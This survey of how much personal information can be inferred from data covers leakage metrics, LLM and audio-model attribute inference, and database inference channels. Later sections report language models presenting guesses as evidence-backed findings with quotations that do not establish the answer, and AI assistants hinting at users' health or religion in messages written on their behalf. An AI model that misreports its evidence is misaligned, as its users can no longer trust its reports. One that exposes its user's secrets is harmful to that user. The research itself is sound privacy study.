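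Suppose a leaflet costs the shop $1 to send and brings in $10 if the recipient has the condition. Sending one is profitable only when the recipient's probability of having the condition is above 10%. Without the flags, the shop sends no leaflets and earns nothing. With them, it sends 708 leaflets for $708, takes in $1,200 and makes $492, or about 5 cents for each of its 10,000 customers. The flags change the shop's best action even though its best guess about every customer stays the same.

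Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues (2022), in *Pointwise Maximal Leakage*, avoid having to choose a gain function. They look for the largest factor by which a single observation could multiply the expected gain of any observer, and they prove that it has a simple form:

pointwise maximal leakage = log₂ (largest value of posterior / prior, over all possible answers)

For a flag, this is log₂ 8.5, or 3.1 bits. An observer who profits only from correctly betting that someone has the condition would gain by a factor of 8.5.

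"Pointwise" means that each observation has its own score. Saeidian and colleagues show why this matters by comparing two systems that partly conceal one of three equally likely values. Both have the same average score, but one never lets an observer become more than two-thirds sure of the value, while the other fully reveals it one time in six. That difference would probably matter to a hospital choosing between them, and the average doesn't show it.

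The measure cannot exceed the score for certainty, which is low for common facts. Proof that somebody belongs to a group containing half the population scores only 1 bit, less than a 17% suspicion of a rare illness does. The measure also covers only gains that cannot be negative, as *A Tight Context-aware Privacy Bound for Histogram Publication* (2025) specifies. The shop with the leaflets can lose money on a wrong guess, and its expected gain rose from zero to 5 cents, which makes the ratio infinite. For a business like that, the difference in dollars is more useful.

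### How much depends on the observer

Every figure so far assumes that the shop starts from 2%. The table repeats the calculation for a shop that knows the customer's age and so starts from 20%. All amounts in bits use base-2 logarithms.

| Measure | Shop starts at 2% | Shop starts at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior for a flagged customer | 17% | 71% |
| Posterior divided by prior | 8.5 | 3.6 |
| Rise in percentage points | 15 | 51 |
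| Change in odds | 10 times | 10 times |
| Mutual information | 0.029 bits | 0.20 bits |
| Min-entropy leakage | 0 bits | 0.12 bits |
| Pointwise maximal leakage of a flag | 3.1 bits | 1.8 bits |
| Value of the flags for sending leaflets, per customer | 4.9 cents | 3.2 cents |

The shop that started at 2% learned more as measured by the ratio, but the shop that knew her age learned more in percentage points. The flags are also less useful to the shop that knew her age, because it would have sent leaflets to the whole age group anyway.

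The Privug method lets an analyst explore this dependence before releasing any data. The analyst describes an attacker's beliefs as a probability distribution, runs the release program on simulated datasets drawn from it, specifies what the attacker sees, and computes the attacker's new beliefs with Bayes' rule. Halvorsen, Steffensen and colleagues (2022) used it in *How Attacker Knowledge Affects Privacy Risks* to study a hypothetical release of 500 Danish COVID-19 records with the names removed. Every simulated dataset included a woman called Alice, who was ill and whose age the attacker knew.

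One study compared an attacker who assumed that 20% of people were ill with one who had looked up the Danish infection rates. When Alice was 32 and five other records shared her age, the uninformed attacker's most likely estimate of the chance that she was ill rose from 20% to 33%, or 1.65-fold. The informed attacker's rose from 0.7% to 17%, about 24-fold. The 17% is one in six, because Alice's record was usually the only one of the six marked as ill. The informed attacker ended up less convinced that she was ill but had learned far more from the release. When Alice was 90 and only two other records shared her age, the increase was 43-fold.

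Halvorsen and colleagues found that assuming an attacker who knows nothing can understate the risk. Their uninformed attacker thought all ages equally common. This assumption overstated the risk of identifying people under 80 or learning their diagnosis, and understated it for people of 80 and over, who stand out because they are rare in the real population. Rønneberg, Pardo and Wąsowski (2023), in *Exact and Efficient Bayesian Inference for Privacy Risk Quantification*, warn that an underestimate may lead an organisation to disclose personal data illegally. Their version of Privug computes the attacker's beliefs exactly instead of by sampling, but it works only when those beliefs follow a normal distribution.

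The same difficulty arises when researchers translate epsilon into beliefs. Kazan and colleagues describe three ways to separate what a release reveals about one person from what it reveals about everybody. An analyst can imagine an attacker who already knows every other record, assume that people's records are independent, or compare the attacker's belief with what it would have been if the person had not taken part. They prefer the first because its results are easy to explain. In their example, a manager thinks there is a 50% chance that an employee gave a critical answer in a staff survey. If epsilon is 0.1, the published totals can shift that estimate to no lower than 48% and no higher than 52%.

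Worst-case attackers can also make a reasonable system look useless. Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Worst Case*, derived a limit that takes account of how likely an attacker was to succeed without the release. If that chance is *p* and the targets' records are independent, the chance of success afterwards is at most

exp(epsilon) / (exp(epsilon) − 1 + 1/*p*)

With an epsilon of 8, an attacker who starts with a 50% chance of guessing whether someone is in a dataset could reach more than 99.9%, so the guarantee gives almost no protection. An attacker who starts with a one-in-a-million chance of guessing a password could reach only about 0.3%. Anyone who quotes the 0.3% figure has to justify the one-in-a-million starting chance, which would be far too low for a password like "123456".

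### From learning to expected harm

None of these measures is a measure of harm. For that, one also needs to know what somebody might do with the inference and what it would cost the person. For each customer,

expected harm = Σ*ᵤ* Pr(*u*) × Σ*ₓ* Pr(*x* | data) × cost(*u*, *x*)

Here *u* runs over the possible uses of the inference and *x* over the possible truths about the customer. Each harm is how much worse off she is than she would have been without the data, so a premium increase that her insurer would have made anyway adds nothing.

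The min-entropy leakage in this case was zero, but the flags can still cost customers money. Suppose an insurer is certain to obtain the flags and charges every flagged customer $100 more. The total is 708 × $100 = $70,800. The 120 customers who have the condition pay $12,000 of this, and the 588 without it, who were wrongly suspected, pay $58,800, or 83%.

Other uses hurt different people. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the flags become public, which would do $5,000 of damage to each person who really has the condition. That adds 0.01 × 120 × $5,000 = $6,000 to the expected harm. If the damage is $50,000 each, the risk of exposure adds $60,000, nearly as much as the higher premiums.

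A gain function measures what the observer gains, so it can't substitute for a measure of what the person loses. The two amounts match when an insurer collects a higher premium. They differ when a colleague spreads a diagnosis for amusement, because the colleague gains very little and the person may lose a job.

Organisations that assess privacy risk combine likelihood with impact, but usually in words rather than numbers. *Privacy Risk Assessment* (2017) describes guidelines from NIST, the American standards agency, that rate a "significant" financial loss as a moderate impact and a "major" one as high. It also notes that very few privacy metrics measure risk directly. *Technocracy, pseudoscience and performative compliance* (2023), a critique of NIST's privacy method, says that an organisation that passes data to another may be unable to account for what the recipient does with it. NIST's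 method also defines likelihood in terms of "representative or typical individuals". The typical customer in the shopping example has no flag and pays nothing extra, so an assessor who considered only her would miss the whole $70,800.

A careful shop could estimate some of the inputs, taking the 2% from health statistics, the 60% and the 6% from a study of volunteers, and the $100 from the insurer's price list. Saeidian and colleagues note that the prior is often public or possible to estimate. For example, population maps show where people are likely to be.

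The shop could only put bounds on other inputs, such as what a buyer of the flags already knows about the customers or how likely a sale or a theft is. Some inputs are value judgements that data can't settle, such as how many dollars a humiliation is worth, or whether one loss of $10,000 is worse than a hundred losses of $100. People will also disagree about whether a higher premium harms a customer who does have the condition. If the insurer used the $70,800 to cut everyone else's premium by $7.62, customers as a group would lose nothing, but someone would have to decide whether the transfer was fair.

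### When a limit or a range is enough

Even without knowing an observer's prior, it is sometimes possible to cap how much the observer can learn. Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues, in *Rethinking Disclosure Prevention with Pointwise Maximal Leakage*, define the "leakage capacity" of a system as the logarithm of the largest ratio between the probabilities of the same observation under two different secrets. For the shop the ratio is 60% to 6%, so a flag can raise a customer's probability at most tenfold, whatever the prior. They also allow for guarantees that hold over a range of plausible priors. If the shop's prior lies anywhere between 1% and 20%, a flagged customer's probability ends up between 9% and 71%.

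The tenfold limit assumes that observers differ only in how likely they thought the condition was before they saw the basket. A neighbour who knows that the customer buys these products only when she is ill can draw a much stronger conclusion from the same basket. That clue works like the one about Terry Gross's height. A limit that the shop calculates from its average customers doesn't cover it.

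The most useful limit on harm applies to people who take part in a differentially private study, but it would not help the shop's customers. *Differential Privacy* (2014), which proposes an economic method for choosing epsilon, starts with the expected cost, *E*, that a person would face even if she stayed out of the study. Joining makes no outcome more than exp(epsilon) times as likely, so it can add at most (exp(epsilon) − 1) × *E*. If *E* is $50 and epsilon is 0.1, joining can add at most about $5.26. Nobody has to forecast each use separately, but *E* must cover all of them. *E* is hard to calculate because it depends on which events people fear and what they expect the study to find. The paper suggests estimating a maximum for *E* from particular bad events or from surveys.

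A range may be enough, depending on the decision. Suppose the chance that the insurer buys the flags is between 5% and 30%. The expected cost to customers is then between $3,540 and $21,240. If the shop could delete the flags for $2,000, and a dollar lost by the shop counts the same as a dollar lost by a customer, deletion is worthwhile at both ends of the range. If deletion would cost $50,000, the possible sale doesn't justify it. At $10,000, deletion is worthwhile at the high end of the range but not at the low end, and somebody has to decide whether the shop or its customers should bear the uncertainty.

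The estimate leaves out uses that nobody has thought of. If those uses do more harm than good, the true figure is higher than the estimate. That would only strengthen the case for deleting the flags at $2,000, but it could reverse the decision to keep them at $50,000.

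## Experiments on how much can be inferred

Researchers have run many studies that produce figures like the shop's 60% and 6%. They hide a fact about a person, give a program other data about the same person, and count how often it gets the fact right. A program can also be right by guessing, so the more careful recent experiments try to separate correct guesses from what the data revealed.

### From Facebook likes to ordinary posts

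Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, used the Facebook likes of more than 58,000 volunteers. The volunteers also supplied demographic profiles and took psychological tests, so the researchers could check their predictions. They reduced each person's likes to a smaller set of numbers and fitted a regression for each trait. The regressions distinguished gay men from straight men in 88% of cases, Black Americans from white Americans in 95%, and Democrats from Republicans in 85%. Some of the links were hard to foresee. The University of Cambridge's announcement of the results noted that liking curly fries was associated with a high IQ.

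The 88% is the model's AUC, short for "area under the curve", not the share of men it classified correctly. If someone picks one gay man and one straight man at random, the AUC is the chance that the model gives the gay man the higher score. Random guessing would achieve 50%.

A company that screens a whole population has a harder task, because it isn't given pairs in which exactly one man is gay. Suppose 5% of men are gay and the company sets its threshold to flag only 5% of straight men. If the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, a model with an AUC of 88% would then flag about half of the gay men. Among 10,000 men, it would flag 250 who are gay and 475 who are straight. A flag would raise the probability that a man is gay from 5% to 34%, which is a large privacy loss even though about two in three flags would be wrong.

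For personality, Kosinski and colleagues instead reported correlations, which ranged from 0.29 to 0.43. *Toward Psychoinformatics* explains that a correlation of 0.40 means the likes and the personality test share only 16% of their variance.

Photographs give weaker results than likes. *Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images* (2021) reports an AUC of 72% for telling conservatives from liberals among 862,770 American users of a dating website. People score about 55% on similar tasks.

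Large language models don't need the thousands of examples with known answers that these predictors needed for every trait. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave people's comments to nine such models and asked for eight attributes, including age, income and place of birth. In one example, a commuter complained about waiting at a junction for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers make that manoeuvre. The researchers collected 5,814 comments by 520 Reddit users, and GPT-4's first answer was right 85.5% of the time. Its accuracy was 98% for sex, 86% for location and 63% for income. The work cost about a hundredth as much as it would have with human readers and took 1/240 of the time.

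However, Staab and colleagues inferred the right answers by reading the comments, without asking the Reddit users. They kept only the answers they felt fairly certain about, which left 1,066 of a possible 4,160 (eight attributes for each of 520 users). The 85.5% is therefore how often GPT-4 agreed with a careful human reader on the quarter of the facts about which that reader felt fairly certain. The share of all the facts that a model could have worked out may be much lower. The researchers had also chosen forums where people were likely to reveal such details. On the other hand, the human readers could see the name of each forum and use a search engine, and GPT-4 could do neither.

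Removing obvious clues from the comments only partly prevented inferences, and it worked better on facts the writer had disclosed than on those that had to be inferred. Staab and colleagues used a commercial tool to delete every place, date, age and organisation that it detected. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from 86% to 55%. Across the attributes they tested, accuracy fell from 85% to 44% on the easiest facts, which the writer had more or less stated, but only from 78% to 64% on facts that took some reasoning.

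Yan, Liang and colleagues had more success in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026). Their method finds and rewrites the words a model relies on to infer personal attributes, then adds a string of text that prompts the model to refuse. It cut the accuracy of open models from about 50% to below 5%. An attacker who noticed the string could presumably delete it, leaving only the rewriting as protection.

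### What a voice reveals

Models that accept audio can also infer things about people from how they speak. *HearSay Benchmark* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 of these models on 22,064 clips, mostly from public lectures. The correct answers came from speakers' biographies and other records, so unlike the Reddit answers, they did not depend on anyone's interpretation of the material.

The nine open models averaged 93% accuracy on gender, but only 26% on income and 15% on education. The best of them, Qwen3-Omni-Flash, reached 61% on income and 58% on education. To check that the models were not relying on what the lecturers said, the researchers also gave them written transcripts, and accuracy fell below random guessing.

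Wang and colleagues used blank recordings to check for another kind of guess. A model that usually answers "high income" when given silence may give the same answer when given a voice, whatever the voice sounds like. Some weaker models, such as Kimi-Audio, gave much the same answers for real voices as for silence. The stronger models gave different answers, which suggests that they were using the sound.

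A model may score low because it refuses to answer, even when it could infer the attribute. GPT-4o-Audio got nobody's weight right because it refused every question about weight. When researchers instructed six models not to infer personal attributes, the models' refusal rate rose from 28% to almost 100% for income but stayed below 1% for gender.

### Scoring against a baseline

*Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (Francis and Wagner, 2025) argues that accuracy means little without a baseline. In its example, someone uses a published dataset to predict the sex of construction workers and is right 98% of the time. If 98% of construction workers are men, the dataset has revealed nothing about any individual.

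The simplest remedy is to measure what the new data add to what an observer probably already knows. Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*, did this for 2,623 Americans. Likes and status updates alone predicted income with a correlation of up to 0.43, which means they explained about 18% of the variation. When added to socio-demographic facts, they explained a further 6% to 16%. At the top of that range, most of the apparent privacy loss could remain after accounting for those facts.

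Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, found that some better-known results fail this test. They studied attacks on models trained on personal records. Suppose a hospital lets outsiders query a model that predicts which operation a patient had. An attacker who knows most of a patient's record but not her ethnicity tries each possible ethnicity to see which makes the model most confident about the operation she really had. Researchers had counted correct guesses as leaks from the model.

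Jayaraman and Evans compared such attacks with imputation, which statisticians use to fill gaps in a table from patterns in the other rows, and which does not use the hospital's model. When they tried to infer people's race in American census records, always guessing the most common race was right 78% of the time, and imputation was right 82% of the time. One published attack was right 65% of the time, and another only 6%. The best attack, which combined the model's outputs with imputation, reached 83%, so the model added almost nothing to what the attacker could infer from similar records.

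There was an important exception. The attackers in those tests had plenty of similar records to learn from, but a real attacker might have very few. Jayaraman and Evans also designed an attack that looks inside the model for the ten artificial neurons whose activity best tracks the sensitive value. They asked each method to pick the 100 patients most likely to be Hispanic, and counted how many really were:

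| Similar records the attacker has | Imputation | Attack by querying the model | Attack from inside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62% | 60% | 64% |
| 500 | 39% | 42% | 51% |
| 50 | 24% | 33% | 50% |

About 28% of the patients were Hispanic, so picking names at random would find a Hispanic patient about 28% of the time. An attacker with 50 records and no model did no better than that, but the same attacker was right half the time when given access to the model's inner workings.

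The attacker learned a pattern in the population from the model and could apply it just as well to patients whose records were not used in training. Differential privacy did not prevent this, just as it could not protect Maria, the shopper who took no part in the medical study. Bun and colleagues argued in 2021 that learning such a pattern is science. Jayaraman and Evans reply that this argument removes the privacy risk only when the attacker already knows the pattern.

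### Testing against people outside the dataset

Francis proposes a stricter baseline for organisations that want to publish data. The organisation removes one person's record from the original data, trains the best predictor it can on everyone else, and tests whether it can predict that person's hidden attribute. It then attacks the version it plans to publish, with the person included. Any improvement in prediction over the baseline is the privacy loss from including that person. Earlier researchers had made similar comparisons, but their baseline was too weak because it used the anonymised data and the same attack.

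The score is the share of the remaining room for improvement that the attack achieves:

anonymity loss = (attack − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

An attack that scores 0.95 against a baseline of 0.75 therefore has a loss of 0.8, while one that scores 0.3 against 0.1 has a loss of only 0.22. Each score combines how often the predictions are right with the share of people the attacker chooses to make predictions about. Earlier methods averaged over everybody, so they could miss an attacker who is certain about a few people and ignorant about the rest. In Francis's own tests on moderately anonymised data, the earlier approach rated as safe more than a quarter of the attacks that his method flagged as risky.

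A better baseline can also shrink an alarming result. In 2014 Fredrikson and colleagues reported that a model for choosing doses of the drug warfarin leaked information about the patients whose data it was trained on. Their attack did 22% better than a guess based on the most common values. But they had also run the attack on patients outside the training data, and Francis points out that it did only 3% better on the training patients than on these others.

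The Census Bureau used its reconstruction of the 2010 census to predict people's race and ethnicity. In 2022 Francis showed that assuming everyone belonged to the largest group in their census block gave better predictions. The Bureau then looked only at people outside that group, and in 2023 it reported that it could predict race and ethnicity with 95% precision for 0.3% of the population, or about 900,000 people.

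The two baselines can give opposite answers about the same person. Francis would record no loss for Maria, because a predictor that had learned from everyone except her would still put her chance of having the condition at 17%. Jayaraman and Evans compare an attacker who has the model with one who does not, so they would count the full rise from 2% to 17% if the shop could not have learned the pattern elsewhere. An agency deciding whether to include someone in a dataset needs Francis's baseline, while a customer who wants to know what the shop can now work out about her needs the one Jayaraman and Evans use.

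Francis's baseline also assumes that people's records are independent. If a husband and wife have nearly identical records, the baseline predictor can still use his after hers is removed. It then predicts her data better than it should, so the privacy loss looks smaller than it is.

### Separating leaks from lucky guesses

A baseline corrects for guessing, but it does not explain a wrong answer. The data may not contain the fact, or the program may have failed to find it. Al Ameen (2026), in *Reading Is Not Leaking*, a study from September 2026, separates these possibilities with an identity:

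accuracy = leakage rate × reading accuracy + lucky guessing

The leakage rate is the share of questions whose answers can be found in or inferred from the public record. Reading accuracy is the share of those questions that a program answers correctly. Lucky guessing is the share of all questions that the program answers correctly even though their answers can't be found in or inferred from the record.

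Suppose a company's website answers 20 of the 100 questions a rival might ask. One program gets 15 of those 20 right and also happens to be right about 25 of the other 80, so its accuracy is 40%. Another program gets the same 15 right but leaves the other 80 unanswered, so its accuracy is 15%. The website has leaked the same amount of information in both cases.

Al Ameen, an independent researcher, applied this to 16 synthetic firms. Each had a set of private facts and 18 months of invented public records, such as filings, job advertisements and interviews. Four language models and two versions of Al Ameen's analyser, which runs on an ordinary laptop, tried to answer 128 questions on subjects such as debts, suppliers and planned takeovers. For 56 of the questions, none of the six programs gave a correct answer about any firm.

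The records may still contain information about those 56 questions, and a better program might answer some of them. The number fell from 61 to 56 when Al Ameen added the latest of the six programs. The leakage rate is still unknown because nobody has gone through the records and marked which answers they support.

Guessing had a large effect on the scores. Always giving the most common answer was right in 479 of 1,842 cases, or 26%. The full version of Al Ameen's analyser was right in 512 cases, but it had labelled 465 of those answers as guesses. Of those guesses, 359 were "no". Most firms are not about to be taken over, and firms don't announce that they aren't, so the program guessed "no" correctly without any evidence.

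The language models often presented guesses of this kind as findings. Al Ameen told them to quote their evidence and to say when there wasn't enough. Mistral Medium gave 156 correct answers with genuine quotations, but in a blind check the quoted text established the answer in only 42 of them. For Llama 3.1 the figure was 3 out of 98. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, with 35 out of 54, though it answered far fewer questions. An investigator who trusted the quotations would have greatly overestimated how much the records revealed.

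To test reading separately, Al Ameen took 20 questions that no program had answered correctly, wrote 63 short news articles that stated 235 of the true answers, and added the articles to the firms' records. Because these answers were now in the records, any miss was a failure of reading. The analyser at first found only 15 of the 235 facts. After Al Ameen wrote rules for the types of fact it had missed, it found 188, or 80%, while the language models found between 120 and 171.

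The analyser fell well below that 80% when Al Ameen froze it and had another model rewrite the facts as interviews, podcasts and analysts' notes. It found 38 of the 233 facts that an independent check confirmed, or 16%, and a later version found 64. A firm that had used the analyser to check its own records would have been falsely reassured. Even this test was easier than working out a fact from scattered hints, because the articles stated each fact plainly.

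### Why synthetic people were easier to guess

Al Ameen repeated the exercise with 16 synthetic people and 97 questions about matters such as health, beliefs and daily routine. A program that always gave the most common answer, without opening anyone's file, would be right in 798 of 1,515 cases, or 53%, twice the rate for firms.

Language models did better, but not always by much. Al Ameen counted an answer as correct if any of several models got it right. Even on this generous count, the models got 8 to 256 more answers right than guessing would have, depending on which version of the people's data they read.

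Al Ameen also tried to mislead an observer who used activity logs to work out when people woke up and went to sleep. Adding about 14 fake searches per person cut the observer's correct answers from 21 to 11 out of 32. But a second estimation method, which the fake searches were not designed to counter, went from 16 correct answers to 18. People who add false data to hide a habit would therefore have to know how an observer will analyse the data.

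These numbers should not be applied to real firms or people. The 53% depends on how the generators built 16 imaginary lives, and a real population could be more or less predictable. Al Ameen examined the same firms and people many times while designing the analyser, so most of its scores are not independent tests, and they come without margins of error. When given real public documents about Apple, the original analyser answered only 10 of the 128 questions, and two of those answers were plainly wrong.

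The identity does not depend on any of this, because it is arithmetic that applies to any test of the same kind. It also helps explain Staab and colleagues' 85.5%. They scored GPT-4 only on facts a human reader had found in the comments, so their figure is close to a measure of reading accuracy. Estimating how much Reddit users reveal would also require the leakage rate.

### Secrets that an assistant hints at

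People increasingly let AI assistants write messages for them, and an assistant may reveal things that its user would have left out. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu et al., October 2026) tested assistants that remember facts about their users and write to hotels, restaurants and colleagues on their behalf.

The test combines ten invented people, ten sensitive attributes and ten routine tasks into 950 instances, leaving out implausible pairs such as a pregnant man. The attributes include diabetes, pregnancy, Islam and financial distress. Each assistant's memory held 27 ordinary statements about the user and three that pointed to one attribute, such as a tax record that listed insulin. The assistant then answered a message, such as one about a conference hotel. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, read the reply without seeing the memory and made at most three guesses about the writer. Huang and colleagues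 measured leakage only on tasks that an assistant could complete without acting on the sensitive memories.

For the control group, they removed the three sensitive statements and ran the same tasks again. They wrote the leakage as

leakage = average of [maxᵢ I(*y*ᵢ) − maxᵢ I(*y*ᵢ⁰)]

Here *y*₁ to *y*₅ are five replies from an assistant with the sensitive memories, and the replies marked with a zero come from the control group. I is 1 if any of the reader's guesses matches the attribute and 0 otherwise. The maximum is 1 if the reader guesses the attribute from any of the five replies. If the reader also guesses diabetes from a control reply, the case scores zero, since something other than the sensitive memories could have prompted the guess.

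The table gives the results when Huang and colleagues told the assistants not to overshare sensitive information.

| Model | Stated the attribute | Reader's first guess was right | One of three guesses was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.0% | 21.0% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.9% | 14.6% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 13.0% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.9% | 23.9% | 27.4% |
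| Muse Spark 1.3 | 14.7% | 33.4% | 37.4% |

*The last two columns are after subtracting the control group.*

The first three models almost never named the secret, but the reader could still infer it in 16% to 25% of cases. The instruction helped, since GPT-6.1 Sol's figure was 41% without it. Making that model reason for longer did not help. Removing the name of the condition from its memory did not help either, because the surrounding details were enough to infer it.

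Many of the clues were in requests that nobody had asked the assistant to make. For example, it might ask for a fridge for medication, a low-salt meal or a return before sunset on Friday. Huang and colleagues suggest that it could ask whether the room has a fridge without mentioning the medication.

The gap between stating and hinting depends partly on how the two were defined. A reply counted as stating the attribute only if it contained a word from a fixed list, such as "Jewish" or "Judaism". A request for a certified kosher meal counted as a hint, although most people would regard it as nearly the same as stating the attribute. The figures are also for the worst of five replies. If only one of the five revealed the attribute each time, the rate for a single reply would be about a fifth of the figure in the table.

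Within those limits, InferPriv gives stronger evidence than a raw accuracy score. The two groups differ only in the sensitive memories, so the extra correct guesses must come from those memories or from random variation between replies. The result is an average across invented users and ten tasks, for one particular reader. A real hotel could not use it as the probability that its own guess is right, because many guests who ask for less salt may not have high blood pressure.

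These averages are even weaker evidence of harm to a particular person. Huang and colleagues treat every correct inference as a violation because the recipient cannot unlearn it, but they did not test what a recipient would do next. Researchers who use data from participants' own phones can at least ask them whether an inference is true, but they still don't know how it would later be used. In the formula for expected harm, this kind of experiment helps estimate how likely an observer is to learn the truth, but not how likely each use is or the harm it would do. The benchmark counts each correct guess as one leak, however it is used. For example, a hotel that guesses that a guest is pregnant may offer her a quieter room, while a manager who guesses the same thing from her travel request may leave her off a project.

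## Finding the routes by which information can be inferred

An organisation would rather learn that its data reveal a pregnancy before an outsider infers it. Designers of military databases faced a similar problem in the 1980s, because users with a low security clearance could sometimes combine facts they were allowed to see and infer a secret. Researchers called such a route an inference channel. Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues surveyed the early work for the US National Computer Security Center in *Inference and Aggregation Issues In Secure Database Management Systems*, which describes three types of channel: deductive, abductive and probabilistic.

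To illustrate all three, suppose a company lets its staff see who has which job title and which salaries go with each title, but keeps secret who earns what.

| Job title | Staff | Salaries for that title |
|---|---|---|
| Junior clerk | Lena, Tom | $40,000, $40,000 |
| Vice-president | Omar, Ruth, Sam | $180,000, $210,000, $260,000 |

Both junior clerks earn $40,000, so anyone can work out Lena's salary exactly. This channel is deductive because the secret follows from the permitted data by logic alone. Omar's title leaves three possible salaries. A colleague who knows that he is the longest-serving vice-president, and assumes that the longest-serving earns the most, will conclude that he earns $260,000. This channel is abductive because it works only if someone supplies a missing assumption. Without the assumption, each salary has a one-in-three chance of being Omar's. Whether that counts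 as a probabilistic channel depends on how much certainty the company allows.

### A second path to the same fact

A designer can look for inference channels in advance by drawing each attribute in the database, such as name or salary, as a point and joining any two attributes that appear in the same table with a line. The designer labels each line with the clearance a user needs to see that table, then looks for a second path between the two ends of a connection that should stay secret. Following a path requires the highest clearance of any line along it. If the second path requires a lower clearance than the direct one, the database may have a channel.

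*Inference and Cover Stories*, an article from the in-house journal of the US National Security Agency, gives the example of an organisation called XYZ that specialises in Russian. This is confidential, so users without clearance see a cover story that its specialty is "Language". To stay believable and useful, the entry also gives XYZ's real phone number. The unclassified phone book shows which employee has that number, and an unclassified education table shows that the employee's specialty is Russian. This route lets users infer XYZ's specialty without the confidential clearance they would need to look it up directly.

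This check uses only the structure of the tables, so it finds potential channels. A second check, made while the database is in use, tests whether the actual entries complete the path. If nobody in the phone book has XYZ's number, the path is incomplete. Hinke, Delugach and Chandrasekhar devised a faster way to search for second paths, using the table structure and a list of functional dependencies, which are rules that one attribute determines another.

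Once designers find a channel, they can remove the phone number, replace it with a false one or raise the clearance needed to read one of the tables. Each remedy has a drawback. If the company in the salary example hid everyone's job title, nobody could work out Lena's pay, but staff would also struggle to find the right person to ask about an invoice. Ashby and colleagues add that some data are already public, so reclassifying them achieves nothing, and that raising the clearance for one item can open new channels.

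### Watching what people ask

A map of the tables misses inference routes that depend on the data in them. The University of California, Davis project page *Inference Detection in Database Systems* points out that a job title doesn't determine a salary in general, since vice-presidents may earn different amounts, but it may do so for junior jobs. The UC Davis system therefore audits each user's queries and the rows returned. It looks for five kinds of inference, illustrated here with invented examples.

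| Kind of inference | Example |
|---|---|
| Unique characteristic | Two answers both include the only employee aged 64, so the user can join the name in one to the salary in the other. |
| Logical implication | Everyone in the Leeds office belongs to the northern division. If everyone in that division earns $40,000, so does everyone in Leeds. |
| Overlapping | Exactly one manager works in sales. One answer lists the ages and salaries of sales staff, another lists the ages and names of managers, and only one age appears in both, once in each. |
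| Complementary | A user has matched every name in a team but one to a salary. The last name must go with the last salary. |
| Functional dependency | All junior clerks earn the same, so the title gives the salary. |

In *The Design and Implementation of a Data Level Database Inference Detection System*, Yip and Levitt describe a prototype with a sixth rule, which uses the conditions of one query to split the results of another. The prototype compares the answer to each new query with everything the user has already seen or could have inferred. It then repeats the comparison with each new inference, because one completed row may help to complete another.

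Keeping such a record takes a lot of computing resources. The prototype performed better on larger databases and when users retrieved few rows, so Yip and Levitt thought it could be practical for people who look up a small part of a large database. They could also check two people who might be working together by combining their queries, but only if someone already suspected them.

Auditing does have an advantage over the map, because it shows who has gathered the pieces of information, whereas a second path may exist for years without anyone following it. The UC Davis work is meant to force an attacker to ask more questions, rather than to catch every inference. A separate system for spotting unusual behaviour might then detect the extra questions.

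### Why no search is complete

Even when everything relevant is in the database, a full search can take too long. UC Davis describes the general problem as NP-complete, meaning nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly. For example, an auditor may need to know whether two differently worded conditions always pick out the same people. With 30 yes-or-no attributes, there are about a billion combinations to check, and with 60 there are about a billion times as many. Even so, shortcuts work in many practical cases.

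Ashby and colleagues report that, for most systems of reasoning worth studying, a program can confirm an inference that exists but may run for ever if there is none. An organisation that wants to know its data are safe may therefore never get an answer. If the program is still running after a week, the organisation can't tell whether there is no inference to find or the program hasn't found it yet.

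The most serious obstacle is what users know from outside the database, a problem that faster computers would not solve. Many early researchers assumed that users reason only from the database's contents. Real users also draw on expertise, gossip and common sense, so Ashby and colleagues concluded that there can be no general solution.

Their survey includes one reassuring argument, by a researcher named Marks. If a job title doesn't determine a salary in the data, then no valid chain of reasoning leads from the title alone to the exact salary, even if it uses general rules from outside the data. This argument covers only exact conclusions, and it no longer applies once someone knows an extra fact about Omar, such as his length of service.

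### Setting a limit on what each user may believe

*Securing Databases from Probabilistic Inference* (Guarnieri, Marinovic and Basin, 2017) presents Angerona, a system for channels that let users infer that a secret is probable, but not certain. An administrator gives it a list of secrets, a model of what each user believes at the start, and a limit that the probability each user assigns to each secret must stay below. Before answering a question, Angerona works out what the user would believe after each possible answer, and it refuses to answer if any of those beliefs would reach the limit.

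In their example, every patient has a 5% chance of lung cancer. Smoking adds 25 percentage points, and each parent with cancer adds 15. Carl and his father Bob smoke, but his mother Alice does not. Mallory, a researcher, knows all this but has no diagnoses, so she initially believes Carl has about a 35% chance of having cancer. The limit on that belief is 50%. Guarnieri and colleagues also keep the parents' diagnoses secret, but in this variation Alice and Bob both have cancer and have agreed to share their diagnoses.

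| Mallory's question | Her belief about Carl if the answer is yes | If the answer is no | Angerona's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does Alice have cancer? | 49.5% | 34.5% | Answers yes |
| Does Bob have cancer? | 60% | 45% | Refuses |

Angerona would refuse the second question even if Bob were healthy, because refusing only when he was ill would reveal his diagnosis.

The protection depends on how well the administrator has described Mallory. Suppose a neighbour has already told her that Bob is ill. Her estimate then starts at about 46% and rises to 60% when Angerona answers her question about Alice, while Angerona's records put it at 49.5%. Mallory could also ask only about Alice and get a colleague to ask about Bob. Angerona would answer both of them because it keeps a separate record for each user.

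Guarnieri and colleagues acknowledge that how to determine precisely what attackers know is still an open problem. Their approach could be extended to cover several possible sets of beliefs for the same user, but not infinitely many. The administrator must therefore know which facts are secret, how they relate to other facts, how strong those relationships are and what each user already believes.

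Someone also has to choose the limit. With a 50% limit, Angerona would allow the jump from 2% to 17% in the shopping example, although an insurer could act on it. A lower limit doesn't always help. If the limit for Carl were 30%, Mallory's belief would exceed it before she asked anything. Angerona does not protect a secret from a user whose belief is already above the limit, so it would answer both questions and her belief would rise to 60%.

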